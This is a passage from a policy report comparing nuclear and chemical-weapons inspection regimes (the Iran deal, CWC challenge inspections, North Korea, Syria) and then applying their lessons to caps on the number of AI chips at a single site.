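The Obama administration replied that traces of uranium would reveal what Iran had done. Uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years, so Iran could not wait for the traces to decay, and even a very small leak leaves many particles. When uranium hexafluoride gas leaks into moist air, it forms a solid called uranyl fluoride. One milligram of uranium makes nearly 400 million uranyl fluoride particles a thousandth of a millimetre across. A crew that removed 99.999 percent of them would leave about 4,000.

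Iran had already shown how difficult it is to remove traces of uranium from a building. In 2003 it delayed sampling at the Kalaye Electric workshop in Tehran for months and renovated the building. Inspectors still found particles of enriched uranium, and Iran later admitted that it had tested centrifuges with uranium there. But the inspectors had to work out whether some of the particles had come from Pakistan on imported parts.

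Iran's demolition of the Lavisan-Shian site in Tehran supports the critics. Workers tore down the buildings and removed soil before inspectors took samples in 2004. The IAEA found no nuclear material but warned that the demolition would have made any such material very hard to detect. A demolition on that scale is visible from space and would raise suspicion, but it would not prove what had been inside.

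The argument from uranium traces is convincing for a working enrichment plant, but not for a workshop that makes rotors or for tests of a bomb's explosives that use no uranium, because neither leaves enriched particles to find.

Even if the evidence survives, a delay uses up warning time. The 24 days are a small part of a twelve-month breakout, but they are longer than the 18 days Iran would need to break out if it had secretly kept 300 kg of gas enriched to 20 percent.

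### Challenge inspections of chemical sites

Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member state ask the OPCW to inspect any place in another member state, whether declared or not. The accused government must let the inspectors in, but it has the right to protect secrets unrelated to the suspicion.

The OPCW's Executive Council can stop an inspection only by a three-quarters majority, according to NTI's *Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*. That means 31 of its 41 members must vote to stop it within 12 hours, and neither the accuser nor the accused takes part. A suspected government therefore cannot block an inspection just by deadlocking the Council.

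Part X of the Chemical Weapons Convention's Verification Annex, *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, sets the timetable. Suppose the accused government learns the location at noon on Monday and the team lands at midnight, after the minimum 12 hours' notice. The government must start recording the vehicles that leave the site by noon on Tuesday and bring the team to the site's edge by noon on Wednesday.

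The two sides may still disagree about where that edge is. The accuser draws a perimeter at least 10 metres outside any building. The host can gain time by proposing a different perimeter, but it must include the whole requested area, so the host cannot use it to exclude a building. If the two sides cannot agree within another 72 hours, the host's perimeter becomes final. The inspectors must get inside by noon on Saturday, five days after the notice. For declared plants the process is much faster, and the briefing before entry can last no more than three hours.

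While inspectors are outside the site, they can take air, soil and waste-water samples and film the exits in a band up to 50 metres wide around the perimeter. They can also check departing vehicles, with limits to protect secrets. But they may not search people or private cars, and nobody has to record traffic for the first 24 hours after the notice. A site could therefore easily remove a few flasks, though removing a production line without leaving traces would be much harder.

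The procedures differ most in who can start them and how a host can delay:

| Procedure | Notice before entry | Places covered | Who starts it | What the host can do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unannounced access to commercial plants | About 2 hours | Centrifuge halls | IAEA | Exclude nights and holidays, in some countries |
| Additional Protocol | 2 or 24 hours | Nuclear sites and certain other places | IAEA | Limit access and offer other proof, with no fixed deadline for disputes |
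| JCPOA, declared plants | Daily visits on request | Natanz and Fordow | IAEA | No agreed right to refuse |
| JCPOA, disputed places | Up to 24 days | Undeclared places in Iran | IAEA | Negotiate, then accept a majority decision |
| CWC challenge inspection | Up to 5 days | Anywhere in a member state | Any other member state | Negotiate the perimeter and limit what inspectors see |

### Why no government has requested one

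According to BIS, the US agency that escorts OPCW inspectors at American industrial sites, no challenge inspection has taken place anywhere. OPCW inspectors have only practised them, for example in a US trial that finished in August 2001.

In the treaty's first five years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of breaking it but never asked for an inspection. This suggests that the lack of requests isn't due only to deterrence, the hopeful explanation that governments do not cheat because they know an inspection could follow.

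One reason may be that Part X requires the accuser to submit "all appropriate information" behind its concern, which might expose a spy or an intercepted message. The accuser also risks embarrassment if the inspectors find nothing, and a clean report would help a government that had hidden its work well. The accused might then retaliate by requesting an inspection of the accuser. Governments can avoid most of these risks by asking for clarification privately, which the treaty also allows.

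Syria was the most obvious opportunity for a challenge inspection. The United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian sites on 14 April 2018, a week after a chemical attack in Douma. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested an inspection instead, and questions their choice of one target. Under the convention, inspectors could have been inside a suspected site within five days of the notice. However, an OPCW team investigating the attack under a separate mandate could not enter Douma until 21 April because of security problems.

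The political costs and the risk to intelligence sources explain the American record on Iran better than deterrence does. No government has made a request under this procedure in nearly thirty years, so one planning to cheat probably does not worry much about it.

### How managed access would work in a factory

Suppose a government believes that a foreign factory is making sarin, but the factory's operators say they make a secret coating for military aircraft. The factory has 40 rooms, and the coating process uses three large vessels.

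Part X allows staff to put away papers, log off computers and cover control panels and vessels before the inspectors enter. In return, the host must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it has covered has nothing to do with the suspected violation.

The inspectors ask to swab the outlet of a covered vessel. A full chemical analysis might reveal the recipe for the coating, so the two sides agree that the instrument will show only whether scheduled chemicals or their breakdown products are present. The breakdown products matter because sarin decomposes in water, leaving methylphosphonic acid, which lasts much longer. A negative result counts in the factory's favour, although thorough washing could also produce one.

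The host then offers other proof. It lifts part of the cover to show that the vessel's pipes lead to the coating line, and lets an inspector look into the next room from the doorway. It might also open its purchase records to show that the factory has not bought the ingredients for sarin. The host decides how much of the cover to lift, so the inspectors have to judge whether they saw the part that mattered.

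For the remaining rooms, the host can agree to a number and let the inspectors choose which ones to enter. If the sarin work occupies 2 of the 40 rooms and the inspectors pick 10, the chance that they choose at least one of the two is

1 − (30 × 29)/(40 × 39) = 44 percent.

With 20 rooms it rises to 76 percent. Samples from a shared drain or air duct would improve the odds without opening another door.

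The inspectors have 84 hours for all this unless the host agrees to more. Their report must describe how much access they had and how far the host cooperated. If the host kept a room closed and offered no other proof, the accuser and the Executive Council would learn of it from the preliminary report, which is due within 72 hours of the team's return.

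## How the limits held and how they failed

Inspectors can report a breach, but only governments can act on it. Judging these agreements therefore means asking both whether anyone detected the cheating and whether anyone stopped it. The known cases make inspectors look slightly more effective than they were, because undetected breaches are missing from the record.

### Iran within the limits, 2016 to 2019

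The IAEA verified and monitored Iran's commitments from 16 January 2016 until 8 May 2019, and Iran largely kept them during that time. The agency recorded two small breaches, both of the deal's 130-tonne cap on heavy water, which some reactors use. Iran held 130.9 tonnes in February 2016 and 130.1 tonnes that November, and each time it shipped the surplus abroad within weeks. Neither excess mattered militarily, but the agency detected both, even though each was less than one percent of the cap.

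President Trump announced on 8 May 2018 that the United States was leaving the deal, and then restored American sanctions. No inspector had reported a breach that would have justified this. Iran kept to the enrichment limits for another year while European governments tried, without much success, to make up for the trade it had lost.

The deal recorded Iran's position that it would treat restored sanctions as grounds to stop carrying out its commitments "in whole or in part". Iran therefore maintained that its later steps were lawful, which the Europeans disputed.

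### Leaving the deal in stages

Iran dropped the limits gradually, starting with those that were easiest to restore.

| Date | What Iran did |
| --- | --- |
| July 2019 | Exceeded the 300 kg stock limit and enriched above 3.67 percent |
| September 2019 | Dropped the limits on research and began accumulating enriched uranium from newer centrifuges |
| November 2019 | Resumed enrichment at Fordow |
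| January 2020 | Announced that it would no longer observe any limit on centrifuge numbers |
| January 2021 | Began enriching to 20 percent at Fordow |
| February 2021 | Ended the inspections that went beyond its basic safeguards agreement |
| April 2021 | Began enriching to 60 percent at Natanz |
| June 2022 | Removed the agency's remaining JCPOA cameras and monitors |
| November 2022 | Began enriching to 60 percent at Fordow |

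Iran announced most of these steps in advance to pressure the other parties. The IAEA usually confirmed them within days, but that is weak evidence that it would have caught a secret breach.

Nobody managed to reverse the steps. The United States had already reimposed its sanctions, so it had little left to threaten short of force. Britain, France and Germany started the deal's formal dispute process in January 2020 but did not complete it. Talks on restoring the deal failed in 2022.

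Iran also began to use access as leverage. The IAEA's Board of Governors, the 35 governments that oversee the agency, passed a resolution criticising Iran's lack of cooperation, which Iran used as an excuse to remove the cameras in June 2022. It started 60 percent enrichment at Fordow after another such resolution that November.

By November 2024 Iran could make its first 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium in a week or less, using only four cascades of advanced centrifuges and part of its stock of 60 percent enriched uranium, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report November 2024* (2024). The institute warned that the IAEA might not detect this promptly if Iran delayed its inspectors.

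The SWU formula gives a similar result. Producing a bomb's worth of uranium from 60 percent enriched feed, with the waste at 20 percent enrichment, takes about 62 SWU. Four IR-6 cascades, each providing 912 SWU a year, would finish in six days. The deal had kept the time needed to produce a bomb's worth at about twelve months.

### The undeclared change at Fordow

The best-documented test of the inspectors came in January 2023 at Fordow, the plant inside the mountain. Iran had two cascades of 166 IR-6 centrifuges each there, which it had previously run separately. In November 2022 it told the IAEA that it could also run them as a connected pair, and on 22 November inspectors confirmed that the pair was enriching uranium from 5 percent to 60 percent. One of the cascades had modified pipework that made it easier to reconfigure.

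Three days later the agency told Iran that it intended to inspect Fordow more often and more intensively. The IAEA set out what happened next in a report of 1 February 2023:

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 16 January | Inspectors make an unannounced visit. Later that day, Iran changes how the two cascades are connected. |
| 21 January | Inspectors return unannounced and find connections "substantially different" from those Iran had declared. Iran then tells them when it made the change. |
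| 23 January | The agency writes that Iran has failed to meet Article 45 of its safeguards agreement, because it did not declare the change in advance. |
| 25 January | Iran hands over an updated description of the plant, and inspectors check it on site. |

Inspectors had to compare the piping with Iran's description of it to find the change, because Iran was still feeding in uranium enriched to 5 percent and producing uranium enriched to 60 percent, as it had declared.

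Inspectors also took swabs at Fordow on 22 January. The laboratory found particles enriched to as much as 83.7 percent, well above the declared level and close to weapons grade. Iran attributed them to unintended fluctuations while it was adjusting the cascades. The agency found no sign that Iran had collected uranium at that level, and by May it had no further questions.

The head of Iran's atomic energy organisation called the agency's account of the cascade change "incorrect", according to the Crisis Group, which researches conflicts. But Iran had itself told inspectors the date of the change, and it supplied the missing paperwork within four days of their discovery.

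If the change had been the start of a breakout, finding it in five days would have left inspectors about a week to spare. At 5.2 SWU a year per machine, the two cascades could do about 4.7 SWU a day. Iran's stock of 60 percent uranium grew from 62.3 kg in October 2022 to 87.5 kg in mid-February 2023, so in January it already had enough for one bomb, and the remaining 62 SWU of enrichment would have taken the cascades about 13 days. At the 4 to 14 unannounced visits a year usual for commercial plants, the average wait for the next visit would have been 26 to 91 days, which is too long.

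Iran made the change on the same day that inspectors had visited. An operator may assume that inspectors who have just left won't be back for a while, so a second surprise visit soon after the first is valuable.

The discovery led to very little. Iran corrected its declaration but was not required to undo the new connections. The agency could visit more often but was still negotiating over other measures it considered necessary.

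The rule Iran broke came from its permanent safeguards agreement under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Iran had abandoned the JCPOA's limits by January 2023, and without the older safeguards agreement, inspectors might not have been in the building.

### The strikes of June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement because of "many failures" since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material and activities at several places. The same day, Iran told the agency that it would open a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, and replace the IR-1s in six Fordow cascades with IR-6s. Inspectors planned to visit the Isfahan site on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day. The United States attacked three nuclear sites on 22 June, and the campaign ended two days later.

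IAEA inspectors had been inside Fordow on 10 June and the Natanz pilot plant on 11 June. They knew that Iran's three working enrichment plants held 125 full cascades, and they had an up-to-date estimate of how much uranium Iran held at each level of enrichment. The bombing destroyed or badly damaged all three plants, but it also caused the IAEA to lose almost all its information. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and on 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with it.

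Chatham House's *The IAEA and Iran reached an agreement on inspections* (2025) pointed out that governments would now have to rely on their own intelligence, leaving negotiators without agreed facts. That makes a new limit harder to negotiate, because a cap on centrifuges or uranium has to begin with a count.

### How UN sanctions came back

The JCPOA's designers had worried that Russia or China would use its Security Council veto to protect Iran from sanctions. Under Resolution 2231, the old UN sanctions would therefore return 30 days after a party to the deal complained of serious non-performance, unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could restore the sanctions by vetoing that vote, and none could use its veto to block them.

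Britain, France and Germany made the complaint in late August 2025, weeks before the power was due to expire. Sanctions returned on 28 September, as the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* reports. The six restored resolutions require Iran to suspend all enrichment.

The mechanism worked as written, but it did not get inspectors back into the bombed plants and may have delayed their return. In Cairo on 9 September, Iran and the IAEA had agreed on procedures for inspecting all declared sites. Iran said it would suspend that arrangement once sanctions returned. It formally ended the arrangement on 20 November, the day the Board passed another resolution, which Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, blamed for disrupting cooperation, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. But the agency had reported earlier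 that month that Iran had taken no steps to implement the Cairo agreement, so it is unclear how much the sanctions and the resolution set back inspections.

### Iran in 2026

Talks between the United States and Iran in Geneva in February 2026 ended without an agreement. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked again, and the agency stopped its work in Iran once more. A ceasefire followed on 8 April. In a memorandum signed on 18 June, the United States and Iran gave themselves 60 days to reach a final agreement on the nuclear programme and sanctions, but they missed the 17 August deadline, according to Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026).

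In June, the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, insisted that inspections of Iran's nuclear sites were "going to happen" (Euronews, *IAEA chief says inspections of Iran's nuclear sites 'going to happen'*, 2026). In November, he told the Board that the only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power plant (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

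The table compares what inspectors last knew with what they can account for in December 2026.

| Item | Last known | December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uranium enriched up to 60% | 440.9 kg in June 2025 | Amount and location unverified |
| Uranium enriched up to 20% | 184.1 kg in June 2025 | Amount and location unverified |
| Uranium enriched up to 5% | 6,024 kg in June 2025 | Amount and location unverified |
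| Installed centrifuges | Over 20,000 in June 2025 | Number that survived unknown |
| Centrifuge production and spare machines | Workshops last monitored in February 2021 | Unknown, and the agency cannot restore the full record |
| Isfahan enrichment plant | Declared in June 2025, never inspected | Location, condition and contents unknown |
| Bushehr power plant | Inspected | Still inspected |

The 60 percent uranium is the most worrying item. It contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, enough for ten bombs at 25 kg each, the same number Grossi has given. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the 60 percent uranium and estimated the rest from the plants' operating records. PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify* reports that the agency's guidelines call for monthly checks on such material. About eighteen checks are therefore overdue.

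The whole stock is also easy to move. As gas in cylinders it would weigh roughly 650 kg, not counting the containers. Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 percent in a tunnel complex at Isfahan. In early 2026 the agency saw regular vehicle traffic around the entrance in commercial satellite images, but it could not tell from them what the vehicles carried. The agency asked to inspect the tunnels, and Iran replied that they had been "subjected to illegal military attacks", according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026).

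Iran blames the American and Israeli attacks for the loss of access. Its ambassador to the agency said safe access to the bombed sites was "materially impossible". Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) reports that a foreign ministry spokesman said any "non-compliance" stemmed from the attacks. The Western governments reply that the agency sees no technical obstacle to its return.

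Iran's explanation is reasonable for a collapsed tunnel or a site that might be bombed again. It does not account for the June 2025 finding, which came before the first strike and concerned much older activities. It is also weak for the 13 declared facilities that the agency lists as unaffected by the 2025 strikes. In the months before its June 2026 report, the agency had not been able to inspect any of these facilities outside Bushehr.

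On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's Board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council, the first such referral in 20 years, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). The agency's statute requires a report after a finding of non-compliance, but the Board had waited 15 months to give Iran a chance to cooperate (UK Government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026)). Russia and China voted against, and the Council was unlikely to act, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The mechanism that had prevented a veto from blocking the return of UN sanctions had expired, so any permanent member could again veto measures against Iran.

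In early December Araghchi said diplomacy was still possible if the United States showed sincere intent. In 2015 Iran agreed to ship out most of its enriched uranium. It now refuses to send its stock abroad, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*.

### Two readings of the deal

Supporters of the JCPOA can base much of their case on timing. Iran kept the enrichment limits while the United States honoured the deal and for a year afterwards, and every serious breach came later. On this reading, the limits worked until Washington abandoned them. Better inspections would have made no difference, because no verification system can keep a party from leaving an agreement. In June 2025, the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* still described an urgent need for a verifiable deal to limit Iran's programme.

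Critics argue that the deal paused a capability that Iran could rebuild whenever the politics changed, because it let Iran keep the halls at Fordow, thousands of stored centrifuges and a research programme on better models. They point out that Iran went from exceeding the deal's 3.67 percent enrichment limit to producing 60 percent enriched uranium in only 21 months.

The IAEA paused its investigation of Iran's secret nuclear work from 2015 to 2018, while the deal was in effect, according to Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2025), in *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025*. The agency later concluded that until 2018 Iran had kept undeclared nuclear material or heavily contaminated equipment at Turquzabad, a site in Tehran. So while inspectors were confirming that Iran kept to its limits at declared plants, Iran was hiding leftovers of an older programme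 elsewhere. Turquzabad came to light after Israel stole Iran's nuclear archive in January 2018.

The readings differ more over what to blame than over what happened. The critics' best evidence is probably the deal's research allowance, which let Iran test small numbers of IR-4s and IR-6s, the models it later used to make most of its 60 percent uranium. Scrapping the stored IR-1s would have slowed Iran's recovery, but its engineers would have kept what they had learned about the newer machines.

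The best evidence for the JCPOA's supporters is what Iran could have done without it. In 2015 Iran was two to three months from having enough material for a bomb, with more than 13,000 centrifuges that it later removed and a large stock of uranium that it later gave up. Without a deal, it could have started its expansion from that position, four years earlier than it did. The JCPOA delayed that expansion, but the parties did not use the time to agree on what should come next.

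### North Korea's frozen reactors

A limit on named sites failed differently in North Korea. Under the Agreed Framework, signed with the United States in October 1994, North Korea froze its nuclear complex at Yongbyon. It shut down a small reactor and the plant that could extract plutonium from its spent fuel. It also stopped building two larger reactors, one of them at another site. In return, it was to receive two modern power reactors, which are less suited to making bomb material, and 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until the first reactor was ready.

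The freeze held for eight years. IAEA inspectors stayed at Yongbyon to monitor the idle plants, and North Korea kept about 8,000 spent fuel rods there in sealed canisters. The freeze also stopped work on two unfinished reactors, which the CIA estimated in 2002 could have produced about 275 kg of plutonium a year. That would be enough for more than 30 bombs, using the IAEA's figure of 8 kg per bomb.

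Meanwhile North Korea was pursuing uranium enrichment, the other route to a bomb. In the late 1990s it obtained sample centrifuges from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. The Agreed Framework did not mention enrichment, but it committed North Korea to take steps to implement an earlier agreement with South Korea that banned it. Inspectors at Yongbyon had no right to search the rest of the country. American intelligence agencies detected the enrichment effort, largely from the materials North Korea was trying to buy.

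The United States confronted North Korea in October 2002 and stopped the oil shipments soon afterwards. In December North Korea broke the seals, disabled the cameras and expelled the inspectors. It announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003, extracted plutonium from the stored fuel and tested its first bomb in October 2006. In 2010 it showed the American nuclear scientist Siegfried Hecker a hall at Yongbyon that it said held 2,000 centrifuges.

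The discovery of North Korea's enrichment programme led to the end of the plutonium freeze, which was working. There is still disagreement about whether Washington should have kept the freeze while it argued about enrichment. In 2002 the enrichment programme was years from producing a bomb, while the spent fuel rods stored in canisters held enough plutonium for several. Storing the rods in North Korea had the same weakness as storing centrifuges in Iran, since the host government could take them back as soon as it expelled the inspectors.

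### Destroying the declared chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention has its best record on the destruction of declared stockpiles, which was also the easiest part to check. The OPCW has verified the destruction of every declared stockpile, including those of Russia and the United States, which had held about 94 percent of the total. Inspectors compared the munitions with the declared inventory and watched the destruction plants operate, so they did not have to infer the result from paperwork.

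The Chemical Weapons Convention required members to destroy their stockpiles by April 2007, or by April 2012 with an extension. Russia finished in September 2017 and the United States in July 2023. Other governments tolerated the delays because inspectors could see the stockpiles shrinking and because destroying old munitions safely was slow and expensive.

Watching a declared weapon burn proves that it is gone. It says nothing about weapons that a government left off the list.

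### Syria's incomplete declaration

Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack on the Damascus suburb of Ghouta killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and the last of them left the country in June 2014. Removing that much during a civil war was a considerable achievement.

The declaration was inaccurate, however. The OPCW set up a special team in 2014 to check it. The team's samples contained traces of chemicals that Syria had not declared, and Syria repeatedly amended its account. By the end of 2024 the team had raised 26 issues and resolved only 7. The unresolved issues involved potentially large quantities of chemical agents and munitions.

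The evidence also included a sarin attack that killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. A joint UN and OPCW investigation held the Syrian government responsible. Russia then vetoed an extension of the investigators' mandate. In 2021 the convention's members suspended Syria's voting rights in the OPCW, a penalty they had never used before. The suspension had no visible effect on President Bashar al-Assad's government, which still did not resolve the remaining issues.

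Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new authorities promised to cooperate with the OPCW. Its teams began work in Syria in March 2025. They have since visited sites that Assad's government never declared, taken samples and interviewed people who worked in the programme. The OPCW estimates that more than 100 locations may have been connected to chemical weapons, far more than Assad admitted. Some may turn out to be harmless, and looting or bombing may have destroyed the evidence at others.

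The inspectors had been right about the declaration for a decade, but they learned where to look only when the government changed.

### The Novichok poisonings

In September 2017 the OPCW congratulated Russia on destroying the last of its declared chemical weapons. In March 2018 someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter Yulia with a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England. Both survived, but a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died in July after her partner found a discarded perfume bottle that contained the poison. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, but Russia denies involvement.

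The OPCW's laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the agent and found it very pure, but could not determine where it was made. More than two dozen countries expelled about 150 Russian diplomats, and several imposed sanctions, but nobody requested a challenge inspection in Russia.

Members of the convention added two families of Novichok agents to Schedule 1 in 2019, and the change took effect in June 2020. That August, the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight from Siberia. The OPCW found a Novichok-type nerve agent in his samples, but it was not listed in Schedule 1. Using it as a poison was still illegal, but governments did not have to declare it as a Schedule 1 chemical or count it towards the one-tonne ceiling.

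A limit on plant size could not have revealed either operation, because a perfume bottle holds less than the 100 grams a year that a small civilian laboratory may make without declaring it.

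## Setting a size limit for an AI site

The 16-chip rule in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues is stricter than the size rule in any other AI proposal, but it only sets the threshold for monitoring. The draft does not cap the size of monitored facilities.

### Why 16 chips

Cost was one reason for the number. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many, and a hobbyist would not exceed the limit by accident.

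Speed was another consideration in setting the limit. At half their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to perform 10^22 operations, the level at which the draft requires approval for a training run. They would take two years to reach the prohibited level of 10^24. An undeclared cluster of this size could therefore run small experiments but would be too slow for a prohibited training run.

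Scher and colleagues expect sites with 10,000 chips to be fairly easy to find. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and think those with fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find. They admit that a 16-chip limit would be challenging to enforce, and that governments might still have to lower it to 8.

The two-year figure applies only to a model trained from scratch. The draft sets a separate limit of 10^23 operations for further training of existing models, which 16 H100s would reach in about ten weeks on the same assumptions. Starting from an existing model saves work, much as starting from low-enriched uranium does for a country that wants a bomb. By mid-2025 there were 50 to 100 models trained with more than 10^24 operations, and developers had published many of them, so no agreement could recall them.

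The definition of a cluster is broad so that owners can't split one up on paper. It covers the chips' total memory as well as their speed. Chips count together if they are in the same building, if links faster than 25 gigabits per second connect them, or if they work on the same task over a network. Three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building would exceed the threshold.

Governments would have 120 days to move all larger clusters into declared facilities. Big data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a larger facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. If a country spread its chips over too many sites to monitor, it could be told to consolidate them further. The draft would therefore tend to make sites larger, whereas a true site cap would make them smaller and more numerous.

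### Other proposals and current laws

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) drafted a worldwide limit on computing power that borrowed principles from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight later proposals. Only four gave numerical thresholds, and only two of those would prohibit computing above a certain speed: *A Narrow Path*, a 2025 plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human*. The table converts their limits into numbers of H100s, counting each as 10^15 operations a second.

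| Proposal | Monitoring or licence required from | Prohibited above | Largest training run allowed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scher and colleagues | 16 H100s | No size limit at monitored sites | 10^24 operations |
| *A Narrow Path* | 100 H100s | 10,000 H100s | 10^27 operations |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 1,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s | 10^27 operations |

The two hard caps differ by a factor of ten, and only the lower one would make a forbidden run impractical at a single site. The higher one would just slow it down. If chips run at 40 percent of peak speed, a site with 10,000 H100s would need about eight years to perform 10^27 operations, while a site with 100,000 would need under ten months.

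Other proposals would exempt smaller sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) focuses on clusters with thousands of high-end chips, because checking smaller ones could mean intruding on consumer hardware. It suggests that a threshold of hundreds of thousands of chips might be practical, since leading developers were already close to that scale in early 2025.

*AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, presents a newer proposal called Plan A. In the scenario, the United States and China jointly regulate advanced AI and delay superintelligence until 2040. According to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), the two countries would track 98.5 percent of chips through audited sites.

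Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, so the remaining 1.5 percent would be about 300,000 chips. If each matched an H100 and one operator could connect them all, they could perform 10^26 operations in about ten days. They would probably belong to many owners, though, which is a good reason to worry more about large hidden clusters than about stray chips.

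Existing laws mostly regulate models and training runs. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) lists the main ones, none of which caps the size of a site. The EU's AI Act requires safety evaluations for general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53 requires developers who train models with more than 10^26 operations to publish safety information and report incidents. The US Executive Order 14110 required reports on training runs above 10^26 operations from October 2023 until January 2025. It also covered sites by requiring owners to report any cluster in a single data centre capable of 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s, but it did not limit how large a cluster could be.

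### How much time a cap would buy

The negotiators of the Iran deal started from the warning time they wanted and worked back to a number of centrifuges. The same method works for chips. The time for a training run is

t = C/(N × s × u),

where C is the number of operations, N the number of chips, s the peak speed of each chip and u the share of that speed the job achieves. At 10^15 operations a second and 40 percent use, one H100 performs

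10^15 × 0.4 × (3.15 × 10^7 seconds) = 1.26 × 10^22 operations a year.

A run of 10^26 operations would take about 8,000 H100s a year. Delaying a smaller run by the same amount would require a proportionally smaller cap.

| Training run | Where the figure is used | Largest site that would need a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10^24 operations | Ban proposed by Scher and colleagues | 80 H100s |
| 10^25 operations | EU AI Act | 800 H100s |
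| 10^26 operations | California's SB 53 | 8,000 H100s |
| 10^27 operations | Bans in *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* | 80,000 H100s |

A cap counted in H100-equivalents accounts for differences in chip speed, so it doesn't have to name a chip model the way the JCPOA had to name the IR-1 centrifuge. If the operator installs chips that are twice as fast, the permitted number falls by half. The cap should also specify the numerical precision, because using 8-bit numbers could cut a year of training to about six months.

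Choosing a row of the table is harder, because nobody knows how many operations it takes to train a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit for this reason, arguing that setting it too high would be far worse than setting it too low.

A year's warning is also realistic only if the operator starts from nothing. A site of 8,000 H100s could perform 10^23 operations, the proposed limit for further training of an existing model, in about nine hours. Iran's centrifuge cap worked only alongside a cap on its uranium stock, and governments cannot ship published models abroad or dilute them, as they could with uranium. A site cap high enough to allow a commercial data centre would do almost nothing to slow further training, so the agreement would need a rule on how operators may use the chips.

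### When several sites work together

Iran's cap of 5,060 centrifuges applied to the whole country. A cap on each AI site does not limit a country's total, so it delays a large training run only if the sites work separately. If ten sites of 8,000 H100s pooled their chips without any loss of speed, they would finish the 10^26 FLOP training run in 36 days instead of a year. For the pooled run to still take a year, the cap would have to be 800 H100s per site.

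Pooling sites slows training somewhat because the sites have to exchange results. This slowdown is shrinking, and Rahman finds that newer training methods need far less communication. Rahman also cites an earlier study that judged it technically feasible to connect 23 large data centres with 4,800 km of optical fibre for a single training run. Together the data centres would draw 10 gigawatts, as much as several large power stations produce.

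An agreement could deal with this by counting sites that train a model together as one site, as the definition proposed by Scher and colleagues does. But the limit would then depend on what operators do over the network, which is much harder to check than the number of chips in a building.

Capping the national total, as the JCPOA did, would be a simpler solution but a drastic one for AI. A worldwide total of 8,000 H100s would be 0.04 percent of the estimated 20.2 million chips. Even if each of 193 countries could have 8,000, the total would be only about 1.5 million.

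### How better algorithms weaken the cap

A cap weakens as developers learn to train equally good models with fewer operations. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimated how quickly this happens. The study combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single scale of ability, then separated the gains due to extra computing power from those due to better methods.

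To do this, they looked at families of models whose developers had used the same methods and data at different sizes. Within a family, ability rose by about 0.168 points each time the training computation grew by a factor of e, or about 2.7. Among the leading models, better methods added about 0.297 points a year. The yearly saving in computation is therefore

e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6.

A result that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.7 × 10^25 a year from now. At a site with 8,000 H100s, the training time would fall from twelve months to two.

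The estimate is rough because it depends on only three families of Meta's Llama models. Across the three, the uncertainty ranges from no saving to a fiftyfold saving each year. The calculation also assumes that large and small runs benefit equally, although Ho and colleagues suggest that savings might come faster for large ones. If they do, a very low cap would weaken more slowly than a high one.

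Other estimates vary widely. Scher and colleagues used an older figure of threefold a year, based mostly on models from before 2023. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the organisation behind the draft agreement, estimated 16- to 60-fold a year using models from 2023 to 2025. MIRI's higher figures describe how quickly others can catch up with an existing level of ability, including gains from training after the first stage. That rate is arguably more relevant to a cap meant to stop a country from reproducing a known dangerous model.

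The table starts with a cap of 8,000 H100s and a run that takes one year.

| Yearly saving in computation | Same result after one year | Same result after two years | Cap needed after two years to restore the full year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
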